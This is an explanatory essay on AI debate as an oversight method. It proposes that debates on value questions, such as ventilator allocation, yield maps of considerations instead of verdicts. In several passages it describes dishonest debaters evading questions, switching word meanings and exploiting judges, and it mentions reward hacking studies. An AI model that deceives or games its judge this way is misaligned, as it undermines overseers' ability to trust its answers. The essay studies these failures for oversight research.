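# AI debate transcripts as maps of considerations rather than verdicts

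## What is AI debate, and why does it end with a winner?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge picks a winner, and developers use that choice, the verdict, to train the debaters. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018. Most experiments since then have used questions with a known correct answer, such as mathematics problems and reading-comprehension tests.

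Many questions have no answer key, such as whether a hospital may take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another who has a better chance of living. Doctors could agree on every survival estimate and still disagree about this, because the answer depends partly on what matters and how much. For value questions like this one, the two systems can still argue, but the transcript is then turned into a map of considerations. A consideration is a fact, principle or consequence that counts for or against an answer without settling it alone. The map records the considerations on each side and how they support or attack one another. It does not include a winner. What we lose by leaving the winner out depends on what the winner was for in the original design.

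### The game

AI systems learn much of their behaviour from human feedback. People compare outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This fails when people cannot tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from this problem. A person may recognise success at a task they cannot do, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. On harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so on. Debate lets the two systems keep criticising each other until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to judge.

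Both debaters see the same question and each states an answer, though the answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its probability of winning. The debaters are trained by self-play, in which one model plays both sides over many games and learns from the results. The strongest Go programs are trained the same way.

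Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when a debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind.

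The design depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They tested it informally with people, using a photograph that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the liar claims it is a dog. The honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green some other way, perhaps as a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater is allowed to reveal.

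The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper was a toy task in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the one arguing for the true digit won on 88.9% of the images.

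Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, lends the bet some support by analogy. An efficient but limited algorithm that checks one system's answers can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The same kind of algorithm judging a debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much larger class and which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no errors and that each question has a definite yes or no answer, so it does not apply directly to value questions.

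All the points and counterpoints relevant to a question form an enormous branching tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both players are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, since a debater with a better line available would have taken it. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want a list of everything relevant to the holiday, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's mild summers. A debater who abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii loses, even if Hawaii is a good idea. The original game therefore rewards leaving out most of the considerations, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants a map of them.

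### The two jobs of a verdict

Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This is slightly different from asking who is right, because a debater can hold the better answer and say little of use in its favour. To reward usefulness, the judge also needs some idea of what matters to the person asking. The judge should also reward a debater who argues successfully that the question is too hard to settle, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with the philosopher Amanda Askell, still emphasises true and useful information and allows ties, but the players are still competing to win.

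Readers can use that win to decide which answer to accept, and the debaters learn from it. In the original design, the learning mattered most. Once training is over, the system can state its answer without a debate. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes it as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". A training signal is the score from which a debater learns what to do more or less of.

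Experimenters have more often measured how well verdicts guide a reader. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had language models judge debates, mostly between stronger models, on nine sets of questions, and counted how often the judge chose the correct answer. They did not train the debaters on these verdicts, but used the judges' accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the training signal those judges would provide. This is a sensible first check, but a judge that is accurate with untrained debaters can be much less accurate with debaters trained to win its verdicts.

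In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained on verdicts using mathematics problems and found that debate helped keep the model from exploiting its judge's errors. In their version of the game, one player proposes a solution and the other criticises it. The judge, a weaker model, votes eight times, and the players split the reward in proportion to the votes, so a six-to-two result gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

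A verdict can thus come in degrees. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, an earlier experiment with human debaters, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for a probability and scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave that debater's answer. If the judge ended at 70% to 30%, the debaters scored about −0.5 and −1.7. Graded scores carry more information than a bare win, but they still rank the two sides, and a debater can still learn to do whatever raises its score.

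Researchers usually measure what the second debater adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues one side and answers the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison, using people in place of the AI. Their judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The people playing the AI had read the stories and could quote short passages. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, where a system learns to sound truthful to people who cannot check its claims. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

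Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that debate did better than consultancy on every task. They caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser is wrong half the time. Debate had a clear advantage over a judge answering without help only when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that consultancy, besides being a control in experiments, has the same structure as much everyday use of AI. One model argues for an answer, and a person decides whether to accept it. For example, a reader who asks a chatbot about the ventilator and gets a recommendation is in a consultancy.

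### Where value questions stood

All of these accuracy figures can only be calculated with an answer key. Irving and colleagues, who invented AI debate, knew that value questions would be harder. They grant that a reader could believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wonder whether arguments can move human judges away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", a phrase that presupposes someone can tell which sentiments are wrong. They list moral questions with biased judges among the experiments still to do.

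People can sometimes check a debate's result, at least in part. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests building on a well-known hiring study, in which researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés under White-sounding and African American-sounding names and found that the name changed the rate of replies. A new experiment could test whether a few steps of debate shrink that gap. Nobody knows which candidates deserve an interview, but most people agree that the name should not decide it. Such an experiment can detect one known bias, but it cannot establish that a debate reached the right answer. The article expects people and cultures to keep disagreeing about good and bad even after ideal reflection.

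*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system they consider does research inside an AI company and has learned honesty through debate. The researchers restrict it to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. This suits their argument because they define honesty as giving correct answers and try to cap the share of mistakes, which makes sense only where an answer can be mistaken. They also expect moral and emotional bias to affect judges less in AI research than elsewhere.

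A commenter on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* defended a similar boundary on philosophical grounds. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. In the commenter's view, ethics has no such answer and calls for moral deliberation, which is a separate problem from getting debate to work. This distinction is coherent, but it doesn't help researchers who want to use debate on value questions. Kenton and colleagues (2026), for example, name "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need methods like debate, although they tested only mathematics.

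### The proposal

The idea of keeping the debate and dropping the verdict has to be assembled from several lines of work, because it has no single founding paper. These include AI debate, formal theories of argumentation, the older practice of drawing arguments as diagrams, and research on language models. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) observes that most studies of debate between models treat it as a way to reach a better final answer, score or verdict. A smaller group of studies examines the arguments themselves, for example by following how debaters introduce, support and refute a claim, or by identifying unstated premises.

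The closest precursor, from medical ethics, is Zohny's *Simulating Ethics* (2025), which presents ADEPT, a system in which six AI personas with different moral outlooks debate a policy. The personas debated four possible rules for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser the second time. The same rule won both debates by four votes to two. It ranks patients by prognosis, breaks ties with a weighted lottery, and never takes a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. The verdicts alone don't show that the nurse and the consequentialist joined the majority in the second debate, that the virtue ethicist left it, or that the argument turned towards legal risk, public trust and the distress of staff who would have to withdraw treatment.

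Zohny's stated aim was to map the ways people justify a decision, and consensus was secondary. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about ADEPT, he says the system is meant to provide "a transparent map of a disagreement". But ADEPT ends with a secret ballot. It produces a log of speeches and votes with a summary, and a reader would still have to work out how the arguments connect.

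The proposal goes further and removes the winner, but keeps the adversarial exchange. Two debaters argue opposite answers to a value question, and each looks for weaknesses in the other's case. A mapper, who may be a person or an AI system, turns the transcript into a map of considerations, and readers receive the published map instead of a verdict. A judge may still evaluate the debate but does not choose a side.

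## Why might a value question call for a map instead of a verdict?

A map takes more work to read than a verdict because the reader still has to reach a conclusion. Four main arguments support withholding the verdict anyway. Each faces a serious objection, and some hold up better than others.

### Nobody can check the winner

A reader should rely on a verdict only as far as there is evidence that verdicts of that kind are usually right. For value questions, nobody can collect that evidence, because nobody has a list of right answers to check the verdicts against. So if the debater who favours moving the ventilator wins, the reader has no track record of accurate verdicts to justify concluding that the hospital should move it.

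In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell want to use debate where there is no other source of truth, and they acknowledge that in such cases nobody can measure whether it produced the correct answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates between language models on 145 moral and opinion questions, with a weaker model as the judge. They could not calculate the judge's accuracy on such questions, so they recorded who won. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Models were also more persuasive when they defended the position they had held before the debate. Yet the more persuasive arguments were not necessarily the better ones, since another model that compared each debater's arguments for opposite sides tended to prefer those against the debater's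 own view, especially for clarity and relevance.

Which debater speaks second should not affect who gets a ventilator, so a verdict that depends on speaking order is faulty. Experimenters can find faults like this without an answer key. But even if they removed every fault they knew about, they would not have shown that the remaining verdicts were right.

One can object that a question may have better and worse answers even if nobody has a known answer to check them against. Irving and Askell describe the right answer as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If such an answer exists, a careful judge's verdict could be evidence of it. A judge's record on other questions might also be a reason to trust the verdict. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs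 predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find or train "superjudges" in a similar way, starting with questions that have known answers.

Tetlock could identify good forecasters because the events they predicted either happened or did not. A superjudge's record would come from questions with checkable answers, and nobody knows whether skill at those carries over to questions about values. A person may be excellent at spotting a false claim about survival rates but have no special insight into how much it matters that a patient is already on the ventilator. The objection counts against the view that all moral answers are equally good, but a reader can't use it to judge how much weight a particular verdict deserves.

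### Whose ranking of values?

A judge who picks a winner on a value question has to rank the values at stake, but the verdict contains only the winner's name. Suppose one judge puts saving the most lives first and another thinks doctors must never abandon a patient they are already treating. The two judges may give opposite verdicts on the ventilator. Readers who see only one of those verdicts cannot tell whether they share the ranking behind it.

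Scientists who advise governments face the same problem. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) warn that experts who do not disclose their value assumptions can become what the political scientist Roger Pielke calls "stealth issue advocates". Experts can do this without intending to mislead anyone.

When the judge is a language model, its stance can be hard to predict even from its own answers. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to matters of taste, and gave them to five models in several roles. As an answerer, a model could take a side or call the question debatable. As a judge, it compared two short answers written for opposite sides and could declare a tie. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.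 The researchers counted both "debatable" and a tie as neutral. These are the results for 100 controversial questions from the website procon.org:

| Model | Neutral when answering | Neutral when judging a debate | Neutral when judging two short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 11% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 28% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 64% | 0.3% |
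| Mistral 7B | 99% | 37.5% | 13% |

The models almost always called these questions debatable when they answered directly, but usually picked a winner when they judged a debate. Debate also made the models less neutral on most other kinds of questions, though Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more neutral on cultural norms.

The researchers also swapped the debaters while keeping the judge the same, and the share of ties hardly changed. Across all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters. Tie rates don't show whether the same side won each time, so they support a narrower claim, that whether a debate produces a winner depends heavily on which model is judging. In moral dilemmas, the researchers noticed that judges often reasoned from total benefit,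 for example by favouring whatever saved more lives.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A judge can also think, without contradiction, that a question is debatable and that one side argued it better. But the verdict is then about the quality of the arguments, and a reader who takes it as an answer to the question misreads it.

One remedy is for the judge to state the ranking of values behind the verdict, as in "If saving the most lives comes first, move the ventilator." Readers would then have an answer and know which ranking it depends on. A set of such statements, one for each ranking that readers might hold, would be close to a map, and argumentation theorists have formal methods for working them out.

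But judges can only state the values they notice. Edenhofer and Kowarsch point out that values enter expert reports through words like "efficiency", "risk" and "development", which both describe and evaluate. A judge who calls one ventilator policy more efficient may not realise that this involves a ranking. A mapper can make the same mistake, but on a map the word appears in a particular statement, where a reader can object to it.

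### What happens to the losing side's points

The losing debater on a value question may have made many true and relevant points. Those points can still matter after the decision, but a reader who receives only the verdict does not see them.

Philosophers have a theory of reasoning in which reasons against a conclusion still count after they are outweighed. Van Laar (2014) explains in *Arguments that take Counterconsiderations into Account* that Carl Wellman introduced the idea of conductive argument in 1971 because he thought deduction and induction did not fit ethical reasoning well. In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion, and in a typical induction, observed cases support a prediction or a general rule. In a conductive argument, a person draws a conclusion about one case from separate reasons about that case, which do not settle the matter conclusively. Some conductive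 arguments resemble a debate because they include reasons on both sides.

The philosopher Trudy Govier developed the theory with an argument for legalising voluntary euthanasia for terminally ill patients, which *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) sets out in full. There are four reasons in favour:

- Responsible adults should be able to choose whether to live or die.
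- Euthanasia would save many patients from unbearable pain.
- It would cut social costs.
- It would spare relatives the agony of watching an undignified death.

On the other side, there is some danger of abuse, and nobody can be sure that a cure won't be found. A person can accept all six points and still conclude that euthanasia should be legal. The danger of abuse still gives them a reason to write safeguards into the law, such as requiring a second doctor's opinion. A legislator who knew only that "legalise" had won the debate might not think to ask for any.

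Govier judges the strength of a reason by looking for exceptions to the general principle behind it. The principle that a practice should be legal if it cuts social costs has many exceptions, so cutting costs is a weak reason. Few people would support closing schools for the blind, for example, even though it would save money. The principle of sparing people great pain has fewer exceptions, so it provides a stronger reason. Yu and Zenker (2019), in *A Dialectical View on Conduction*, interpret such principles as stand-ins for parts of a value ranking that the people arguing accept. If that is right, readers with different rankings will find different reasons strong.

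Neither Wellman nor Govier thought that anyone could measure these strengths. Wellman compared weighing reasons to lifting objects in one's hands, where a person can feel that one is heavier without having any units. The 2010 paper shows that if people score reasons and add up the numbers, the result can depend on the scale they choose. Suppose there are four strong reasons for a proposal, with five moderate and five weak reasons against it. If strong, moderate and weak reasons score 3, 2 and 1, the proposal loses by 12 to 15. If the same reasons score 10, 5 and 2, it wins by 40 to 35. (The paper states the two outcomes the wrong way round, but the result does flip.)

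Possin (2016), in *Conductive Arguments*, argues that conductive arguments are not a usefully distinct type and that some are simply inductive. A defender of maps can accept this, because a sound reason against a decision remains sound whatever logicians call the argument that contains it.

Xie, in *The Notion of On-balance Premise Reconsidered*, finds the metaphor of outweighing too simple, and Hitchcock, in *Appeals to considerations*, says that weighing pros and cons is only one way of judging whether a conclusion follows. If a patient has a right to keep the ventilator, some people would say that this right rules out taking it away, however much good the transfer would do. Two columns of weighted points would misrepresent that view, so a map also has to show how considerations bear on one another.

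A more practical objection is that a verdict doesn't have to discard anything. Courts name a winner and also publish their reasons, sometimes with a dissent. An AI debate could end with both a verdict and a map. I see no logical answer to this objection, because a map can preserve the losing side's points even when it names a winner. To justify leaving the winner out, someone would have to show that readers who see a winner pay less attention to everything else.

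### What a short debate leaves out

A debate has a limited number of turns, so on a complicated question the judge hears only some of the considerations. Those may favour a side that would lose if the judge heard them all. The verdict can then be wrong even if the debaters argued perfectly and the judge made no mistake with the material presented.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made this precise with a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number that depends on those features, such as a patient's chance of survival. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, then reveals one feature to the judge per round. Lying about a feature does not help, because the judge could check it and penalise the liar. At the end, the judge estimates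 the answer from the revealed features. Each debater's reward is the distance of its opponent's answer from that estimate, minus its own answer's distance from it.

If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate reaches the truth, because either debater alone can reveal everything relevant. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. The judge in the model also treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that the debaters selected them.

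Kovařík and Carey also consider a special case that resembles a list of pros and cons. Each feature is an independent piece of evidence for or against a claim, and the strengths add up when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false). Each debater does best by showing its strongest evidence. The judge's error is then the difference between the total strength of the evidence each side left out.

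The same arithmetic can illustrate a value question. Suppose a policy has two large benefits, with weights of 5 and 4, and eight small costs, with a weight of 2 each. If each side gives one reason per round, strongest first, a two-round debate ends with the side in favour ahead by 9 to 4. That side has no reasons left, but the side against has six more. In a longer debate, the side against would take the lead in the fifth round, at 10 to 9, and would be ahead by 16 to 9 once it had given all its reasons.

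A judge can sometimes tell that the reasons left out of a short debate would not change the verdict. If each side gives its strongest reasons first, no unseen reason against the proposal can weigh more than 2. Two unseen reasons could then total at most 4, which would not overturn the proposal's lead of 5, but three could total 6, which would. On a real value question, however, the judge rarely knows how many reasons remain.

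The weights here are also less secure than in the model, where they come from probabilities. A reader who gave each small cost a weight of 1 would still favour the proposal by 9 to 8 after seeing all ten reasons. Showing them all lets readers apply their own weights, but it does not make readers agree.

Irving and colleagues anticipated the problem of many small considerations. A debater can summarize them, for example as "there are eight costs, and together they outweigh the benefits", and let the opponent challenge any part. The judge then has to examine only the disputed part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge may need to inspect only a few bits, or single yes-or-no pieces of information, to decide a debate correctly. About 23 bits are enough for a question that a circuit of a million logic gates could answer, and each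 doubling of the circuit adds one more.

This is a strong objection where a question has a definite answer. It is weaker for value questions, because people disagree about the weights and how to combine them. The opponent can challenge the claim that there are eight costs, and the judge can check it, but there is no similar check on the claim that those costs outweigh the benefits. Irving and colleagues say the summary method works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

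The argument also raises a problem for maps. If the mapper works only from the two-round transcript, the map will contain four of the ten reasons, and its readers may make the same mistake as the judge. The debate has to bring out more of the considerations, because leaving out the verdict doesn't supply the missing reasons.

### Someone still has to decide

If a hospital has two patients who need a ventilator and only one machine, somebody has to choose who gets it. If the AI systems that examined the arguments don't recommend anything, the choice may fall to a tired doctor with less time and an unexamined ranking of values. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed, who may not know whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle but has to pick one quickly. The need to choose is an objection to giving only a map, however good the reasons for a map may be.

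Edenhofer and Kowarsch reply from the practice of scientific advice, particularly large environmental assessments such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. They compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators, and write that a map cannot replace travelling. In their model, researchers set out several routes, with the consequences, uncertainties and value judgements involved in each. The public discusses the routes, and policymakers choose among them.

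They reject the simpler arrangement in which politicians set the goals and experts recommend the means, because learning about the means can change people's minds about the goals. Suppose a government wants to limit global warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest route relies heavily on fuel from crops. Growing those crops could raise food prices, and clearing land for them could release more greenhouse gases. People who learn this may add food security to their goals, or even reconsider the 2°C limit. An expert who only recommended the cheapest route would deny them that choice.

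On this view, the decision belongs to people who have to answer for it. Voters can remove a minister, and patients can challenge a hospital's policy. When the public can see several routes, it is also harder for an official to claim that science left no alternative. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that the model needs further testing, but that the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions already follows it to some extent. In its 2014 report, the group explored several levels of ambition instead of recommending one.

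Mapmakers have power of their own, because they cannot include every route and must choose among them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They recommend that policymakers and other affected people help choose the routes, and that the routes reflect the values in dispute. In an AI debate, whoever writes the question does much of the choosing. If the debaters argue only about whether to move the ventilator, neither has much reason to suggest a lottery. A map can also make a weak case look as good as a strong one.

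The reply works best when there is time. Large assessments take years, while a doctor in an emergency may have minutes. A hospital can partly address this by using a map when it writes the rule its doctors will follow. For questions that depend on disagreements between people, Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or return the question to people for further deliberation. If there is no such action, no time to deliberate, and no rule already written, a recommendation is more useful than a map.

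## What does a map of considerations contain, and how is one made from a transcript?

The map of considerations that a hospital might use to write its rule is a diagram of short statements joined by arrows. People drew diagrams like this long before AI debate was proposed. Reed, Walton and Macagno trace the technique to informal logic and the law of evidence in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*.

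In 1913 the American law professor John Henry Wigmore published a way of charting the evidence in a court case, using shapes for the facts and claims and lines for the reasoning between them. Lawyers had mostly forgotten it by the 1960s, but later scholars revived it. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into parts, including a claim, the facts that support it, and a general rule, which he called the warrant, that explains why the facts bear on the claim. *GroundWork* (2026), a system in which people and language models analyse documents together, sorts statements into Toulmin's categories.

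In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel, who studied planning problems, proposed issue-based information systems, which start from a question, list the possible positions on it, and attach arguments for and against each. The debate website Kialo, which opened in 2017, is simpler. It shows the points for and against a claim on opposite sides of the page, and each point can have its own points for and against. Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022), in *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, call Kialo a notable exception in a field where few tools reach even thousands of people, but add that it simplifies arguments so much that little flexibility remains.

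### The parts of a map

Each statement on a map is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first either counts in favour of the second (support) or counts against it (attack).

Some premises support a conclusion only when combined. "This patient is allergic to penicillin" and "this drug contains penicillin" together give a reason to withhold the drug, but if either is false, that reason disappears. Argumentation theorists call these linked premises. Convergent premises are separate reasons for the same conclusion, such as "the drug is expensive" and "the drug makes people drowsy", so a reader who rejects one still has the other. On a map, linked premises usually meet at a small empty node, with a single arrow from there to the conclusion.

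An attack can also target an inference, in which case it is called an undercut. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, give the example of someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. One critic may reply that the lawn isn't wet. Another may undercut the inference by replying that the sprinkler ran overnight, which accepts that the lawn is wet but challenges the step from there to rain.

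Undercuts matter on value questions because people often accept a fact but deny that it is a reason for anything. An appeal to the first patient's right to keep the ventilator is an example. If the mapper draws it as an ordinary attack on "moving the ventilator would save more life", the map wrongly shows a disagreement about survival rates.

### One bed and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, a woman aged 30 and a man aged 70. The question for debate is whether the woman should get the bed because she is younger.

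The debater arguing yes opens, "She has decades ahead of her, so giving her the bed saves far more years of life. And he's had his turn." The debater arguing no replies, "Nobody's life is worth less because of their age. They have the same right to that bed. We can ask how much good it would do each of them, but we shouldn't count age itself." The first debater answers, "Then let's ask that. She could live another fifty years, and he might have fifteen. He has had a career and watched his children grow up, and she's hardly started." The second responds, "She has heart disease, so she can expect about fifteen years too."

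The mapper begins by splitting the exchange into single claims. There are about nine:

1. She has decades ahead of her.
2. Giving her the bed saves more life.
3. He has had his turn.
4. Nobody's life is worth less because of age.
5. Both have the same right to the bed.
6. It is fair to ask how much good the bed would do each of them.
7. She could live another fifty years and he might have fifteen.
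8. He has had a career and a family, and she has hardly started.
9. Her heart disease leaves her with about fifteen years as well.

Several of these claims repeat one another, so the mapper merges them. Claims 1, 2 and 7 become one node, A, about the years each patient would gain. Claims 3 and 8 become B, about how long each has already lived. Claims 4 and 5 become C, and claim 9 becomes D. The mapper keeps claim 6, a concession, as a note on C.

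Merging claims always loses some distinctions. For example, a career and a family are not quite the same as years lived, and a reader might care about one and not the other. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) describes a design for group discussions that merges near-duplicate claims but links each merged node to the original posts. A map of a debate can do the same, so a reader who doubts a merger can look up the debater's words.

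Next, the mapper restates each node in neutral language that makes sense on its own. For example, "He's had his turn" becomes "The older patient has already had most of a normal lifespan", because the original wording could lead readers to sneer or take offense. "Not this patient" also needs rewording, because it means nothing outside the conversation. Jeuris (2018) argues in *Socratrees* that people can reuse a statement in other discussions only if it is free of context.

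Making the wording neutral can remove too much, however. *HEDGE* (2026), a system that stores the claims made in debates between several AI models, instructs a model to extract "the smallest independently verifiable claims" and to remove opinions and markers of uncertainty. That is reasonable for factual questions, but here it would delete C, which nobody can verify, and change "about fifteen years" in D to "fifteen years". Someone mapping a value question has to keep the opinions and the uncertainty, and remove only the loaded language.

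The mapper then draws the arrows. A and B support giving the younger patient the bed, and C opposes it. D attacks A, because if both patients can expect about the same number of years, the younger one would not gain more. D only takes away one reason for preferring the younger patient, without giving any reason to prefer the older one.

B and C attack each other because they cannot both be right. B consists of two linked premises. One is the undisputed fact that a man of 70 has had most of a normal lifespan. The other is an unstated principle, that a person who has had less life has a stronger claim to more of it. The fact favours the younger patient only if this principle is right, and in that case the two patients do not have equal claims, which contradicts C. The map has no arrow between C and A because the second debater agreed that the hospital may ask how much good the bed would do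 and objected only to counting age itself.

Some extraction software cannot represent that two-way attack. The system that Pirozelli and colleagues built forbids loops so that a conclusion cannot support its own premise. This is a good rule for support, but it also blocks mutual attacks, because two considerations that exclude each other form a loop. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) allows a point in a speech to attack only earlier speech points. If a mapper followed that rule and dated each point by its first appearance, C would attack B and nothing would attack C, because B came first. The map would then favour the later speaker, as the judge did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

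The mapper also tags each node with the value it appeals to, so that readers can see which ranking of values would make it weigh more. The tags need some care. C appeals to equality, but a defender of B could say the same, since B asks that people get equal shares of a whole life. "Equality" would fit both nodes and hide the disagreement between them. More specific tags avoid this:

| Node | Statement | Value | Links |
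|---|---|---|---|
| A | The younger patient would gain more years of life. | Saving the most life | Supports yes |
| B | The older patient has already had most of a normal lifespan. | A fair share of life | Supports yes, attacks C |
| C | Each patient has an equal claim to the bed, whatever their age. | Equal treatment | Supports no, attacks B |
| D | The younger patient's other illness leaves both with about the same expected years. | None (a factual claim) | Attacks A |

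Finally, both debaters see the map and can contest it. Hahn and colleagues propose this step for maps of scientific disputes, with supporters of the rival theories commenting on the map, clarifying it or adding to it before a wider group of researchers evaluates it. In the hospital case, the first debater might ask for a separate node stating the principle that makes B a reason, which B leaves out. The second might want A reworded to include "would usually gain". A sensible rule would let debaters correct their own points and add missing ones, but not delete their opponent's. If they can't agree on a wording, the mapper can print both. This protects against a biased mapper to some extent, but only where one of the debaters notices the bias.

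### Structure during the debate or afterwards

In this procedure the debaters argue freely, and the mapper structures their arguments afterwards. The alternative is to make the debaters argue in a structured form, so that the transcript is already close to a map.

A team at OpenAI moved towards structured debate because free debate kept failing. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people on tricky physics problems, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The dishonest debater could often avoid a precise answer, for instance by pretending not to understand a question and asking a new one in return. That debater also often steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. The judge struggled to remember which objections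 still had no reply. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably.

If the first debater never explains what "had his turn" means, a mapper working from the finished transcript has to guess or leave the node vague. Evasion also distorts what the mapper finds, because a debater who rewords one attractive point several times produces a long transcript with few considerations.

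The team's later rules look much more like a map. In each round, the two debaters simultaneously make their own arguments, each consisting of two to four short claims, and then write objections to each other's arguments. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and the judge's decision on the last and narrowest round settles the whole debate.

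The new format exposed another problem, ambiguity. In one debate, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the tub overflows. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the opponent challenged the increase, but the ice and the air when the opponent challenged the overflow. To address this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't choose a meaning to fit them. Developers can copy an AI debater this way, but the team had to approximate the process with human debaters.

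Value words can be at least as ambiguous as "displacement". "Had his turn" could refer to the years someone has lived or to the opportunities they have enjoyed. The first debater could switch between these meanings when asked about a man of 70 who spent forty years seriously ill. Cross-examination would make the debater choose one before that example came up, so the mapper would know which statement to write down.

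This evidence is limited because Barnes and colleagues report what they noticed while trying out formats, without counts, and because their questions had right answers that one debater was trying to hide. Nobody needs to be dishonest on a value question, but a debater who wants to persuade still has a motive to dodge an awkward question, so I expect the problem to carry over.

To produce maps, their format would have to follow every challenged objection. It now follows one objection per round and drops the others, which suits a judge who has to decide within ten minutes but limits coverage. If every claim drew two challenged objections, and each of those drew two more, a four-round debate that followed them all would examine 30 objections instead of four. That takes more work, but AI debaters can argue the branches in parallel, and no single reader has to go through all of them. The concessions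 are also useful because they show the reader what the two sides agree on.

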